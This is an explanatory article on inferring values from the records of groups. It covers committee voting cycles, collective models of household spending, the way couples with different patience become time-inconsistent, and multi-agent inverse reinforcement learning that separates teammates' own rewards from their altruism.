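# Inferring values from what teams and organizations do

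## Why a group's record does not show one set of values

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. Economists apply it to purchases and votes. AI researchers apply it to demonstrations, clicks and ratings, because people find it hard to write down everything they want a machine to respect. But much of the evidence comes from groups. A household's bank statements, a committee's votes and a company's message archive all contain choices that several people made together, under rules, with unequal power, and often as part of their jobs. Here, a group's record is the stored evidence of what it did, and its members are the people who took part.

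The standard methods for inferring values from choices have shortcomings even for one person, and these are greater for a group. Researchers designed most of these methods for one person, so the easiest way to use a group's record is to treat it as the work of one agent with one set of values. Economists call this the unitary model.

### Reading one person's choices

A woman can walk home from work by three routes. The main road takes 10 minutes. The river path takes 15 minutes, 12 of them beside the water, and a long loop takes 25 minutes, 20 of them beside the water. She takes the river path every evening. Since all three routes were open to her, an economist would infer that she prefers the river path to the other two. Inferring preferences from choices among available options is called revealed preference. If the main road had been closed, her walk would be no evidence of how she ranks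 it.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice and drop mental states altogether, though economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hausman (2012) criticises the view that a preference is just the ranking implicit in someone's choices. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are real phenomena behind behaviour, on a par with electrons in physics. This disagreement matters much more for a group than for one person. Any group that chooses consistently has preferences if a preference is only a compact description of choices. But if a preference is a state of mind, somebody has to be in that state, and an observer needs to know who.

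Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) extends the idea from single choices to whole courses of action. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible under a given reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action. IRL works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would make it a good way to act. Suppose the walker loses one point for each minute of walking and gains $w$ points for each minute beside the water. The road is then worth $-10$, the river path $-15 + 12w$ and the loop $-25 + 20w$. The river path beats the road only if $w$ is above 5/12, and it beats the loop only if $w$ is below 5/4. Her habit of taking the river path puts $w$ between about 0.42 and 1.25, which helps to predict her route in a city she has never visited. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes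 a much larger application, in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

People don't always choose as this arithmetic predicts, so most IRL methods allow for random errors. In the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta U(c))$, where $U(c)$ is its expected value to the chooser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that choices are purely random when $\beta$ is zero, and that the chooser always picks the best option when $\beta$ is infinite. With $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the walker would be about 2.7 times as likely to choose the river as the road.

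Repeated errors are harder to handle. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that IRL assumes a person's behavior is approximately optimal, which fails while the person is still learning. If the walker spent her first month on the main road because she had not yet found the river, a standard method would attribute her choice to indifference to water and put $w$ below 0.42.

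### Wants and ways of choosing

Even when a person chooses perfectly rationally, their behaviour may not determine their reward function. Rawat and Rust give a trivial example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward always fits the observed behaviour exactly, but it need not match what the person wants. Rewards that fit equally well can also give different predictions once the environment changes. Observing the person in more than one environment can solve this problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. The reward is then identifiable, meaning that an observer could in principle recover it from the data because no rival explanation fits as well.

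*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that observing more of a person's behaviour cannot remove the ambiguity about what they want. The paper models a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is everything that turns wants into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$.

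In the sensible account, the walker likes water and mostly gets what she likes. A less artificial rival reverses both parts, so that she hates water and reliably picks whatever she hates most. The two reversals cancel out, so both accounts predict the same behaviour in every city. But an assistant that believed the second account would try to help her by routing her away from the river.

When theories fit equally well, people usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the mirror image adds only the two minus signs to that program. Some absurd explanations are also close to the shortest possible, such as one in which a walker gets a point for whatever she does. Realistic explanations are probably longer because they include details about human bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this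 last point informally and do not prove it, but the mirror-image problem does not depend on it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language.

An assumption from outside the record, such as that people usually try to get what they want, lets us choose between explanations that fit the record equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they note that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. If we already know what people want, we can also infer what they believe, and vice versa. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, economists assumed that a server wants to win the game, and could then infer from the direction of serves what players believed about their chances.

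### What stands between the members and the record

Each member of a group still has a reward function and a planner, but several other factors also affect the choice that enters the record. A decision rule, formal or informal, turns the members' positions into one group choice. An agenda sets which options the group considers, and in what order. Bargaining weights measure how much each member's preferences count in the result; economists estimate them from household spending, among other data. Role constraints are duties, instructions, incentives or penalties that come with a position and make its holder act differently than they would privately.

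One person's behaviour is $p(R)$, and a group's is $P(R_1, \dots, R_n)$, where $P$ includes how the group makes decisions as well as every member's own planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof does not require the planner to belong to a single person, so the same ambiguity applies to groups. It is also much more ordinary in groups, because it arises without imagining a committee that hates what it picks. If a committee renews the same contract every year, all its members may like the supplier, one member may control the budget, or the rules may require a two-thirds vote for any change.

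### Three members and three options

A committee of three will decide how a library spends a grant. Option A is longer opening hours, B is new books and C is a children's room. The members rank the options as follows.

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | A | B | C |
| Librarian | B | C | A |
| Chair | C | A | B |

In a vote between A and B, the treasurer and the chair choose A. Between B and C, the treasurer and the librarian choose B. Between C and A, the librarian and the chair choose C. So the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 2 to 1. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century founder of social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. The group's preferences are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. No set of scores can reproduce the votes, because A's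 score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

A program that fits one score per option will still produce an answer. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train chatbots on human ratings. It sets the probability that A beats B at $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. At the best fit, each option's predicted vote shares must add up to the same total as its observed shares. A gets two thirds of the votes against B and one third against C, for a total of 1. Equal scores predict one half in each contest, which also adds up to 1. The same is true for B and C, so the best fit is a three-way tie.

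*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule: when the data are complete and each option's score can be set freely, the model ranks options by the average share of comparisons each one wins, called the Borda score. Here all three shares are one half, so the fitted scores describe a chooser who does not care which option wins, although every member of the committee does care. Three people flipping coins would have produced the same scores. Recording only the winner of each vote still gives equal scores, since each option wins one contest and loses one.

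Most committees never hold all three votes. They put two options to a vote and set the winner against whatever remains, a procedure that *No Way Out* (2025), a study of agenda manipulation, describes as common in legislatures, academic committees and boardrooms. The order then decides everything:

| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
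| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

Whichever option is left out of the first vote wins. Three libraries with identical committees could therefore make three different purchases, and someone who treated each committee as a single chooser would infer three different sets of values.

Individual ballots reveal part of what the final choice hides. When A meets B first, the chair votes for A over B and then for C over A, which shows the chair's whole ranking of C, then A, then B. The treasurer votes for A both times, so A is the treasurer's first choice. The librarian votes against A both times, so A is the librarian's last choice. Neither member's ballots show a preference between B and C, because the committee never voted on that pair. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that actions alone tend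 to leave values implicit, and they would also consider the justifications people give for their choices.

Ballots can mislead too. So far every member has voted for whichever of the two options they like better. Suppose the members look ahead instead. The treasurer, whose favourite is A, sees that A would lose to C in the second vote, whereas B would beat C. The treasurer prefers B to C, and so votes for B against A in the first vote. B wins that vote 2 to 1 and then beats C. The committee now buys new books, although the rankings, the rule and the voting order have not changed. The treasurer's first ballot also shows the opposite of the treasurer's real preference between A and B.

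Cycles seem to be rare in actual elections, and an option that beats every rival head to head will win whatever the order of the votes, as long as members vote sincerely. But such an option usually does not exist when a decision varies along several dimensions, as a budget does. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield showed in the 1970s that a suitable series of majority votes can then lead to practically any outcome. Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains Kenneth Arrow's proof that no procedure for combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of apparently reasonable conditions.

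Agenda power also matters in practice. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied the problem as members of a large flying club that was about to choose among a few hundred possible fleets by majority vote in a single meeting. They had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that controlling the agenda appears to be enough to control the decision within some range of circumstances, and that nobody yet knew how wide that range was. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) point out that agenda power is limited because whoever sets the agenda still needs a majority to pass each proposal.

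A consistent record can be just as misleading. Suppose the treasurer has a duty to oppose anything with a running cost. Option A, longer opening hours, adds wages every year, so the treasurer must now vote against it. B then beats A by 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and C beats A unanimously. The cycle is gone, B wins whatever the order of votes, and a program that fits scores to the votes ranks B first, then C, then A. This is exactly the librarian's private ranking. An observer could easily take it for the view of the whole committee, although the treasurer still likes A best and the chair still likes C best.

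### Whose values

Suppose the library wants an AI system to help spend its next grant, and the developers have the committee's record to learn from. They need an alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or norms the system should serve. There are at least five candidates, and the same record can support more than one of them.

- The members' values taken together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify this as a common assumption in AI alignment: a system that serves several people should satisfy their aggregate preferences. Someone must then choose how to aggregate, and Liscio and colleagues warn that a single consensus might not represent any individual.
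- The most powerful member's values. If the chair sets the order of votes and puts A against B first, sincere voting delivers the chair's favourite, and a system trained on the outcomes learns to want what the chair wants.
- The group's own values, with the group as an agent in its own right. The committee might hold to a written policy that no member would have drafted alone. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), a monograph mainly about automated sensors, treats group intent as something an observer can detect, for example by identifying whether several drones are coordinating.
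- The values built into the roles. The treasurer's vote against longer hours expresses a duty of care for the library's finances, whatever the treasurer would like personally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a related target for AI systems themselves: standards that suit the system's social role, which everyone with a stake in it has negotiated and agreed.
- The values of the people the group serves. The library's readers cast no votes in the committee. They may care most about a fourth option, such as step-free access, that never reached the agenda and so left no trace in the record.

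## Households that share a budget

Household surveys usually list what a family buys but not who uses it, so a couple's spending appears as a single list of purchases for two people. This is one of the simplest records of group behavior. Economists have studied such records for decades and have the best-developed theory of how to infer several people's preferences from one joint record.

For a long time, most economists who studied households relied on the unitary model, which treats a household as a single decision-maker. *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) attributes this to a lack of data on how couples divide their spending.

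### Chiappori's collective model

In *Rational Household Labor Supply*, Chiappori (1988) proposed a different model, in which each partner has their own preferences. It assumes only that their joint decisions are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other affordable choice would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. The partners may reach these decisions in any way, such as by haggling or taking turns. In *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children*, Gauthier (2025) keeps this assumption and leaves the bargaining as a "black box".

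Under standard conditions on their preferences, an efficient couple, Ana and Ben, buys whatever maximises $U_A + \mu U_B$ within the budget, where $U_A$ and $U_B$ measure how well off each partner is and $\mu$ is Ben's bargaining weight relative to Ana's. The weight can change with prices, incomes and outside circumstances. Bourguignon and colleagues stress that if it never changed, the sum would be a fixed utility function, and nobody could distinguish the couple's purchases from those of a single chooser. A couple can therefore pass every test of the unitary model even if the partners want quite different things.

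*Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) explains that the same purchases can also be described in two steps. A sharing rule first divides the budget between the partners, and each partner then spends their share as they like. Couples don't have to actually do this, but any efficient decision looks as if they had. A partner with more bargaining power gets a larger share.

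Rent and heating are harder to divide because both partners benefit from them. The model gives each partner a personal price, equal to what one more unit is worth to that partner, and the two prices add up to the market price. If a unit of heating costs $1 and is worth 60 cents to Ana and 40 cents to Ben, 60 cents comes out of her share and 40 cents out of his.

### Constant tastes and shifting power

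Suppose Ana and Ben have $100 a month for chocolate and cheese. Ana spends 80 percent of her share on chocolate, and Ben spends 20 percent of his. If Ana's share of the budget is $s$, the fraction that the household spends on chocolate is

$$0.8s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.6s.$$

When the partners have equal shares, chocolate gets 50 percent of the budget. Then Ana's share rises to 75 percent, perhaps because she has found a better job, and chocolate gets 65 percent, even though neither partner's tastes have changed. Anyone who treated the household as a single chooser would conclude that it had come to like chocolate more. Their earlier conclusion, that the household liked chocolate and cheese equally, was also wrong about both partners. A committee's decisions can shift in the same way when its chair gains influence.

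Price changes can show that the single-chooser reading is wrong. Suppose that a portion of either food costs $1 at first, and that with equal shares the couple buys 50 portions of each. Chocolate then rises to $1.10 and cheese falls to 87.5 cents, at the same time as Ana's share rises to 75 percent. The couple now buys about 59 portions of chocolate and 40 of cheese. This new basket would have cost $99.09 at the old prices, and the old basket would cost $98.75 at the new prices. In each month, the couple could have bought the other month's basket and had money left over. A single person with fixed tastes who always prefers having more would never make both choices.

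The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such reversals, including those that run through a chain of baskets. One fixed utility function can explain a list of purchases if and only if the list satisfies GARP.

### Testing couples and single people

In 1998 Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori tested the unitary and collective models using Canadian household budget surveys. For couples, they rejected the unitary model but could not reject the collective model. They did not reject the unitary model for people living alone.

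The collective model of the household can be tested by how purchases respond to prices, even though it leaves the bargaining unspecified. For a single chooser, a small rise in the price of cheese changes chocolate purchases by as much as an equal rise in the price of chocolate changes cheese purchases, after an adjustment for lost purchasing power. A couple can violate this property, called Slutsky symmetry, because prices may also change the balance of power between the partners. That balance is a single number, so every departure from symmetry has to follow one pattern. In matrix terms, the departures have rank at most one for a couple, and at most $S-1$ for a household of $S$ members.

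Browning and Chiappori had to assume a mathematical form for preferences and bargaining, and a wrong form can make a test reject a correct theory. Cherchye and colleagues avoided this by checking purchases directly against GARP and its collective counterpart. They used a Russian survey that followed the same households from 1994 to 2003, with eight observations of each, and compared purchases of 21 kinds of goods, from bread to rent. Their sample was 108 single people and 148 couples, all employed and without children at home. They tested each household separately, so they did not need to assume that different people have similar tastes.

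All 108 single people passed the single-chooser test, but 31 of the 148 couples (21 percent) failed it. All the couples passed the collective test. The single people's results suggest that individual tastes were stable over the period, so Cherchye and colleagues interpret the couples' failures as shifts in bargaining power. That inference requires couples' tastes to be as stable as single people's, and living with someone might well change what a person likes.

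A more serious objection to the perfect score on the collective test is that almost any behaviour might pass. Cherchye and colleagues tested this by simulating households that spent their budgets at random, 1,000 times for each couple. They also tested stricter versions of the collective model that guarantee each partner a minimum share of the budget. The table compares the number of couples who actually failed each test with the average number that would fail if all 148 spent at random, calculated from the study's detection rates.

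| Model | Real couples that failed | Random spenders that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Single chooser | 31 | about 19 |
| Each partner gets at least 45% | 1 | about 6 |
| Each partner gets at least 40% | 0 | about 3 |
| Each partner gets at least 30% | 0 | about 1 |
| No minimum share | 0 | fewer than 0.1 |

With no minimum share, random spending almost always passes the test, so the couples' perfect score is very weak evidence for the collective model. The 40 percent version is more informative, because random spending would fail at least once in 96 percent of simulated samples and the real couples never failed. The evidence against the unitary model is much stronger. Real couples failed the unitary test more often than random spenders would, while about 14 of the 108 single people would have failed it by spending at random if they faced similar budgets.

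Cherchye and colleagues also tried a version in which power could shift only at the points where a couple's purchases broke GARP. It caught random spending in over 10 percent of households even with no minimum share, and every real couple still passed. But the researchers chose those points from the same purchases, and the 117 couples who had already satisfied GARP were bound to pass.

Data on who consumes what make the test more demanding. Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock (2011), in *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights*, asked pairs of people in a laboratory to agree on how to spend a joint budget on wine, orange juice and M&Ms, and observed how much each person consumed. The unrestricted collective model allows all the bargaining power to shift from one person to the other between any two choices, which is implausible. When Bruyneel and colleagues scored models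 on both how well they fit the choices and how much other behaviour they ruled out, the best model allowed bargaining weights to vary only a little. Researchers have since applied the same efficiency test to machines that act together.

### Changes that affect power but not tastes

To tell a change in power from a change in tastes, economists look for something that affects only power. Bourguignon and colleagues call this a distribution factor, a variable that influences what the household decides but changes neither partner's preferences nor the total budget. For example, a British reform in the 1970s began paying child benefit to wives instead of husbands, without changing total family income. If the household made decisions as a single person would, the reform would not affect its spending, because only total income would matter. Economists call this prediction income pooling. Bourguignon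 and colleagues name seven studies that tested and rejected it, including one of the British reform and another by Browning, Chiappori and colleagues.

Earnings are a doubtful distribution factor because they partly reflect tastes. Someone who works long hours may also want to buy different things. So economists have looked for factors outside the couple's control. Esther Duflo studied an extension of South Africa's public pension to a large black population it had previously excluded. She found that the effect on children's health depended heavily on whether a man or a woman received the money.

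Laws can also shift power by changing how each partner would fare if the couple separated. Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix (2002), in *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation and Household Labor Supply*, used American data for 1988 to study divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in the marriage market. Where these favoured women, wives did less paid work and husbands did more. The collective model predicts this if a partner with more power takes some of the gain as free time. However, states with different divorce laws may also have different attitudes to women's work, in which case the law would not be a pure distribution factor. Age has the same problem, since it can affect a person's power and their tastes.

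Two distribution factors allow a further test of efficiency, even when all households face the same prices. Each factor affects purchases only by changing the balance of power, so both must change spending on different goods in the same proportion. Suppose that paying a benefit to the wife raises spending on children's clothes by $6 and lowers spending on tobacco by $3. If a small change in divorce law raises spending on children's clothes by $2, it must lower spending on tobacco by $1. If it doesn't, either the couple is not efficient or one of the two factors also affects tastes or the budget. Bourguignon and colleagues prove that a test of this kind captures everything that efficiency implies for such data. It works whether goods are private or shared and whether or not the partners care about each other.

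### Recovering each partner's share

Given enough variation in household purchases, an economist can work out how the sharing rule changes, but not the size of each person's share. Suppose a couple buys the same $50 of bread every week. Purchase data cannot show who eats it. If Ana eats it all, her share is $50 larger than if Ben does, but the household's purchases are the same in both cases and respond in the same way to every change in circumstances.

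Spending on goods that only one partner uses can show how that partner's share of the household budget changes. Suppose Ana smokes and Ben doesn't, and she spends 10 percent of her share on cigarettes. When her share rises from 50 to 75 percent, the household's spending on cigarettes rises from 5 to 7.5 percent of the budget. An observer who doesn't know her share can still infer that it grew by half, as long as she spends a fixed proportion of it on cigarettes.

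That is enough to recover Ben's taste for chocolate. The household spends a fraction $b + (a-b)s$ of its budget on chocolate, where $a$ and $b$ are the fractions that Ana and Ben spend on it. When $s$ grew by half, chocolate went from 50 to 65 percent of the budget, so $(a-b)s$ must have grown from 30 to 45 points. The other 20 of the original 50 points are $b$.

Ana's starting share is still unknown, but it must have been between about 44 percent and 67 percent of the budget, limits that economists call bounds. A higher share would have exceeded the whole budget after growing by half. With a lower one, Ana would have needed more than her entire share to pay for the chocolate and cigarettes that Ben did not buy.

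In *Sharing rule identification for general collective consumption models*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2012) used survey data for 1999 to 2009 to calculate upper and lower limits on each partner's share of the budget in American couples. They first estimated how households' purchases respond to prices and income, then worked out which divisions of the budget would keep each partner's implied choices consistent. They did not need distribution factors or information on who used what. For more than three quarters of the couples, the limits were less than five percentage points apart.

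By household income, 11 percent of the couples were below a poverty line for two people. When Cherchye and colleagues used these bounds to allow for unequal division within couples, they found that 16 to 20 percent of individuals were below the corresponding line for one person. Treating each couple as a single chooser would miss this difference because it ignores how partners divide their money.

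Another way to get an exact figure is to assume that people keep some of their tastes when they join a couple. Suppose Ana spent 10 percent of her money on cigarettes when she lived alone, and still spends 10 percent of her share on them. If the household spends 5 percent of its budget on cigarettes, her share is half. The assumption matters because any change in Ana's taste for cigarettes after she moved in with Ben would look like a difference in her share. *It's complicated* (2026) tests whether preferences are stable between single people and couples.

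Bargaining weights can also reflect how much partners care about each other, not just their power. Bruyneel and colleagues cite Chiappori's argument that one cannot tell from purchases whether partners are selfish or care about each other's wellbeing. If Ben lets Ana have more because he loves her, the estimated weights look the same as if she had forced him to. The difference may not matter for predicting what the couple will buy next month, but it matters a lot for judging whether the division is fair.

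Designers of software that advises a household have to choose how much each member counts. *FairFRESH* (2026) describes an AI system that recommends food to households and scores each option separately for every member. It compares three rules, which maximise the sum of the scores, the score of the worst-off member, or the product of the scores. The scores are estimates, and a member with a longer history may get higher ones because the system is more confident about them. The sum rule can then favour that member for no good reason. The product rule avoids this problem, because doubling one member's scores doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged.

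### Patient and impatient partners

Differences in patience can make a couple look irrational even when the weight each partner gets in their decisions never changes. Suppose Ana has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning she values next year's enjoyment at 0.9 times this year's, and Ben has a discount factor of 0.5. Each partner applies the same factor again for every further year, so neither changes their mind about a plan merely because time has passed. If the couple gives both partners equal weight, it values each future year's enjoyment at the average of Ana's and Ben's values for that year.

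| Years ahead | Ana | Ben | Couple | Couple's factor for that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The couple discounts the first year heavily and later years less, because Ben cares so little about the distant future that Ana's view dominates there. Suppose they can take a holiday worth 100 points to each of them, or wait a year longer for one worth 138. If the earlier holiday is available now, they take it, since the later one is worth only $138 \times 0.70 = 96.6$ to them today. If the earlier holiday is a year away, they plan to wait for the better one, since $138 \times 0.53$ is about 73 and $100 \times 0.70$ is 70. When the year has passed, they change their minds and take the earlier holiday. Psychologists would call this present bias, a tendency to give in to immediate rewards, if one person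 did it, but neither Ana nor Ben would change their mind alone, since Ana would always wait and Ben would always go early.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that this happens whenever a group maximises a weighted sum of its members' preferences and the members differ in patience. They also prove that any method of combining such preferences into a collective utility function makes the group time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one member. Voting doesn't help, because it produces cycles like the library committee's. In their laboratory experiments, people chose payments on behalf of others who differed in patience. Three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

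Spouses have reasons to differ in patience. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50 percent longer than his. She therefore has more use for savings.

Real spending fits this account fairly well. Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (*Consume Now or Later?*, 2014) analysed a Spanish panel of household purchases. Couples failed the test of time consistency at a high rate, and single people did much better. When Adams and colleagues allowed partners to have somewhat different discount rates, they could explain 97.2 percent of households without assuming that any individual was inconsistent. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a more flexible model always fits at least as well. The contrast with single people is better evidence, because they have no partner to disagree with.

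Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the theorem assumes the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. A group can keep to its plans if its members' weights change over time in proportion to their discount factors. After one year, Ana's weight would rise from 50 to about 64 percent and Ben's would fall to about 36. The couple's discount factor for the coming year would then be 0.76 instead of 0.70, and they would still want to wait for the better holiday.

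Millner and Heal argue that such changes can be fair. In their example, twin sisters inherit a fortune at 60 and a planner divides it equally. Ten years later the impatient sister has spent much more of her half. A planner who still gave both sisters' futures equal weight would now take money from the patient sister and give it to the other, although each had only spent her own share as she wanted. On this view, the patient partner may have gained influence in a couple that keeps to its plans, while the balance of power may have stayed the same in one that keeps changing its mind.

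Anyone who wants to help the couple needs to know why their choice reversed. A budgeting assistant that wrongly blamed weak self-control might offer to lock in the later holiday. That would give Ana what she wanted all along and overrule Ben, who never wanted to wait.

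## Teammates acting together in a simulated kitchen

Unlike a household survey, a record of people working side by side shows what each person did at every moment, but it doesn't show why. A cook who hands a colleague a tomato may enjoy handing over tomatoes, care about the colleague, or expect to benefit from what the colleague does next.

Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning is a way to estimate a separate reward function for each member from such a record. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a version of it on random games and on simulated chefs in a kitchen based on Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and deliver soup together. Their main idea is that an observer can separate what a person wants for themselves from how much they care about others by watching that person work with different partners.

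### Games with imperfect players

The chefs play a Markov game. At each step the kitchen is in some state, such as "one chef holds a tomato and the pot is empty". The chefs all choose actions at the same time, and the state and actions together determine how likely each next state is. Each chef collects rewards and discounts later ones by a factor $\gamma$ per step. A chef's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

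A chef's best action depends on what the other chefs do, so an observer has to assume something about how the players' policies fit together. One option is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) also allows for errors. In state $s$, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp(\beta \bar{Q}_i(s,a)),$$

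where $\bar{Q}_i(s,a)$ is the total reward that the player expects from the action and everything after it, averaged over what the other players actually tend to do. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to everyone at once, with the added assumption that players predict one another correctly on average. As $\beta$ grows, a QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium.

An observer learns more about what teammates value when the teammates make errors. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) show this in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with the stag hunt, a standard game about cooperation. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Each gets 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare, and 0 if they choose differently. If they are in a Nash equilibrium and always hunt stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The other payoffs could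 be anything. For example, the same behaviour fits a game in which two hare hunters would get −1 each, which would make stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does. An observer who settled on that game would expect a hunter to keep hunting stag after the partner had switched to hare, when in fact the hunter would do better to switch too.

The feasible reward set contains every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. It shrinks a lot if the hunters sometimes choose hare. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, the two hunters choose stag 78 and 89 percent of the time, and the observer knows how much they differ in the randomness of their choices. Each percentage gives one equation, and from the two equations the observer can work out that staying with a stag hunter is worth 3 more than deserting for hare, and that joining a hare hunter is worth about 1 more than chasing stag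 alone. The payoffs themselves remain unknown, but these differences rule out the misleading game.

Both papers treat the QRE as unique for given rewards, but there can be several. If both hunters had $\beta = 5$, they could hunt stag almost always in one QRE and less than 1 percent of the time in another. Assuming uniqueness does little harm when inferring rewards from observed play, because the formula above holds in every QRE. The assumption matters more when predicting play, since a team with known rewards could play either equilibrium.

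### Own rewards and altruism

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that each member $i$ of a group of $n$ has an own reward $r_i$ and an altruism level $\lambda_i$, and acts on the effective reward

$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k.$$

The second term is the altruism level times the average of the teammates' own rewards. A member with $\lambda = 0$ ignores the others, one with $\lambda = 1$ gives equal weight to their own reward and the others' average, and one with a negative $\lambda$ prefers the others to get lower rewards. If everyone has $\lambda = n-1$, all members have the same effective reward, which is the assumption behind the single-chooser reading. If everyone has $\lambda = -1$, the effective rewards add up to zero and the members are pure rivals.

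Suppose Cleo's choices show that handing a tomato to her partner Dev is worth 6 to her. Her own reward for doing it may be 6, with no altruism. Or her own reward may be only 2, with an altruism level of 0.5 and a gain of 8 for Dev, since $2 + 0.5 \times 8 = 6$. As long as she works with Dev, she behaves the same way in both cases.

Then Eli, who gains only 2 from a tomato, replaces Dev. Handing it over is still worth 6 to the selfish Cleo, but only $2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$ to the altruistic one. If either Cleo could get 4 by cooking the tomato herself, and $\beta$ is 1, the selfish Cleo would hand it over 88 percent of the time and the altruistic Cleo 27 percent.

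An observer who sees the 27 percent can solve for both Cleo's own reward $r$ and $\lambda$. Her behaviour with Dev gives $r + 8\lambda = 6$ and her behaviour with Eli gives $r + 2\lambda = 3$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 2$. If Eli had also gained 8, the two equations would have been the same and the ambiguity would have remained. The observer must also work out from Dev's and Eli's behaviour what each of them gains.

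### Identification by regrouping members

A real task has many steps, which creates further ambiguity. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who watches only one group cannot fully determine its members' own rewards, even if the observer knows their altruism levels. One can assign every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\phi(s)$, called a potential, and add $\gamma\phi(\text{next state}) - \phi(s)$ to the reward for each step. Over any course of events, these additions cancel out except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the players behave as before.

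For example, suppose holding a tomato has a potential of 5 and $\gamma = 0.9$. A chef gets an extra 4.5 for picking up a tomato and loses 5 for putting it down one step later. Discounted to the time of the pickup, that loss is 4.5, so the two cancel out. The chef seems to like picking up tomatoes and dislike putting them down, but it behaves exactly like a chef without these added rewards.

Observing Cleo with a new partner can break this tie. Dev's habits affect which states follow from Cleo's actions, so from her point of view he is part of the environment. Extra rewards that cancel out when she works with Dev will usually not cancel out when she works with Eli, so changing her partner helps in the same way as moving a single person to a second environment.

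Villin and Dimitrakakis also state how different the two groups must be. For each action $a$ that a member can take, let the matrix $T_a$ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one group, and let $T'_a$ contain them in the other. The condition is that

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma T_{a_1} & I - \gamma T'_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma T_{a_m} & I - \gamma T'_{a_m} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1,$$

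where $m$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. The rank counts the columns that carry independent information. It can't reach $2|S|$, because adding the same constant to all of a member's rewards never changes behaviour. If the partners in both groups behave identically, the two halves of the matrix are the same, the rank is at most $|S|$, and the second group adds nothing.

Suppose the observer knows the altruism levels and sees one member in two groups that meet this condition. If that member is selfish, the observer can work out their rewards up to a constant. If not, some ambiguity remains, because a change in the teammates' rewards could offset a change in the member's own. Seeing every member in two such groups removes this ambiguity. It also reveals the altruism levels if the observer did not know them, because no adjustment to the rewards can offset a change in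 altruism in both groups at once. For tasks done in pairs, three people are enough, as long as each works with both of the others. The proof relies on the teammates' rewards varying, because nobody could measure Cleo's concern for partners who have nothing at stake.

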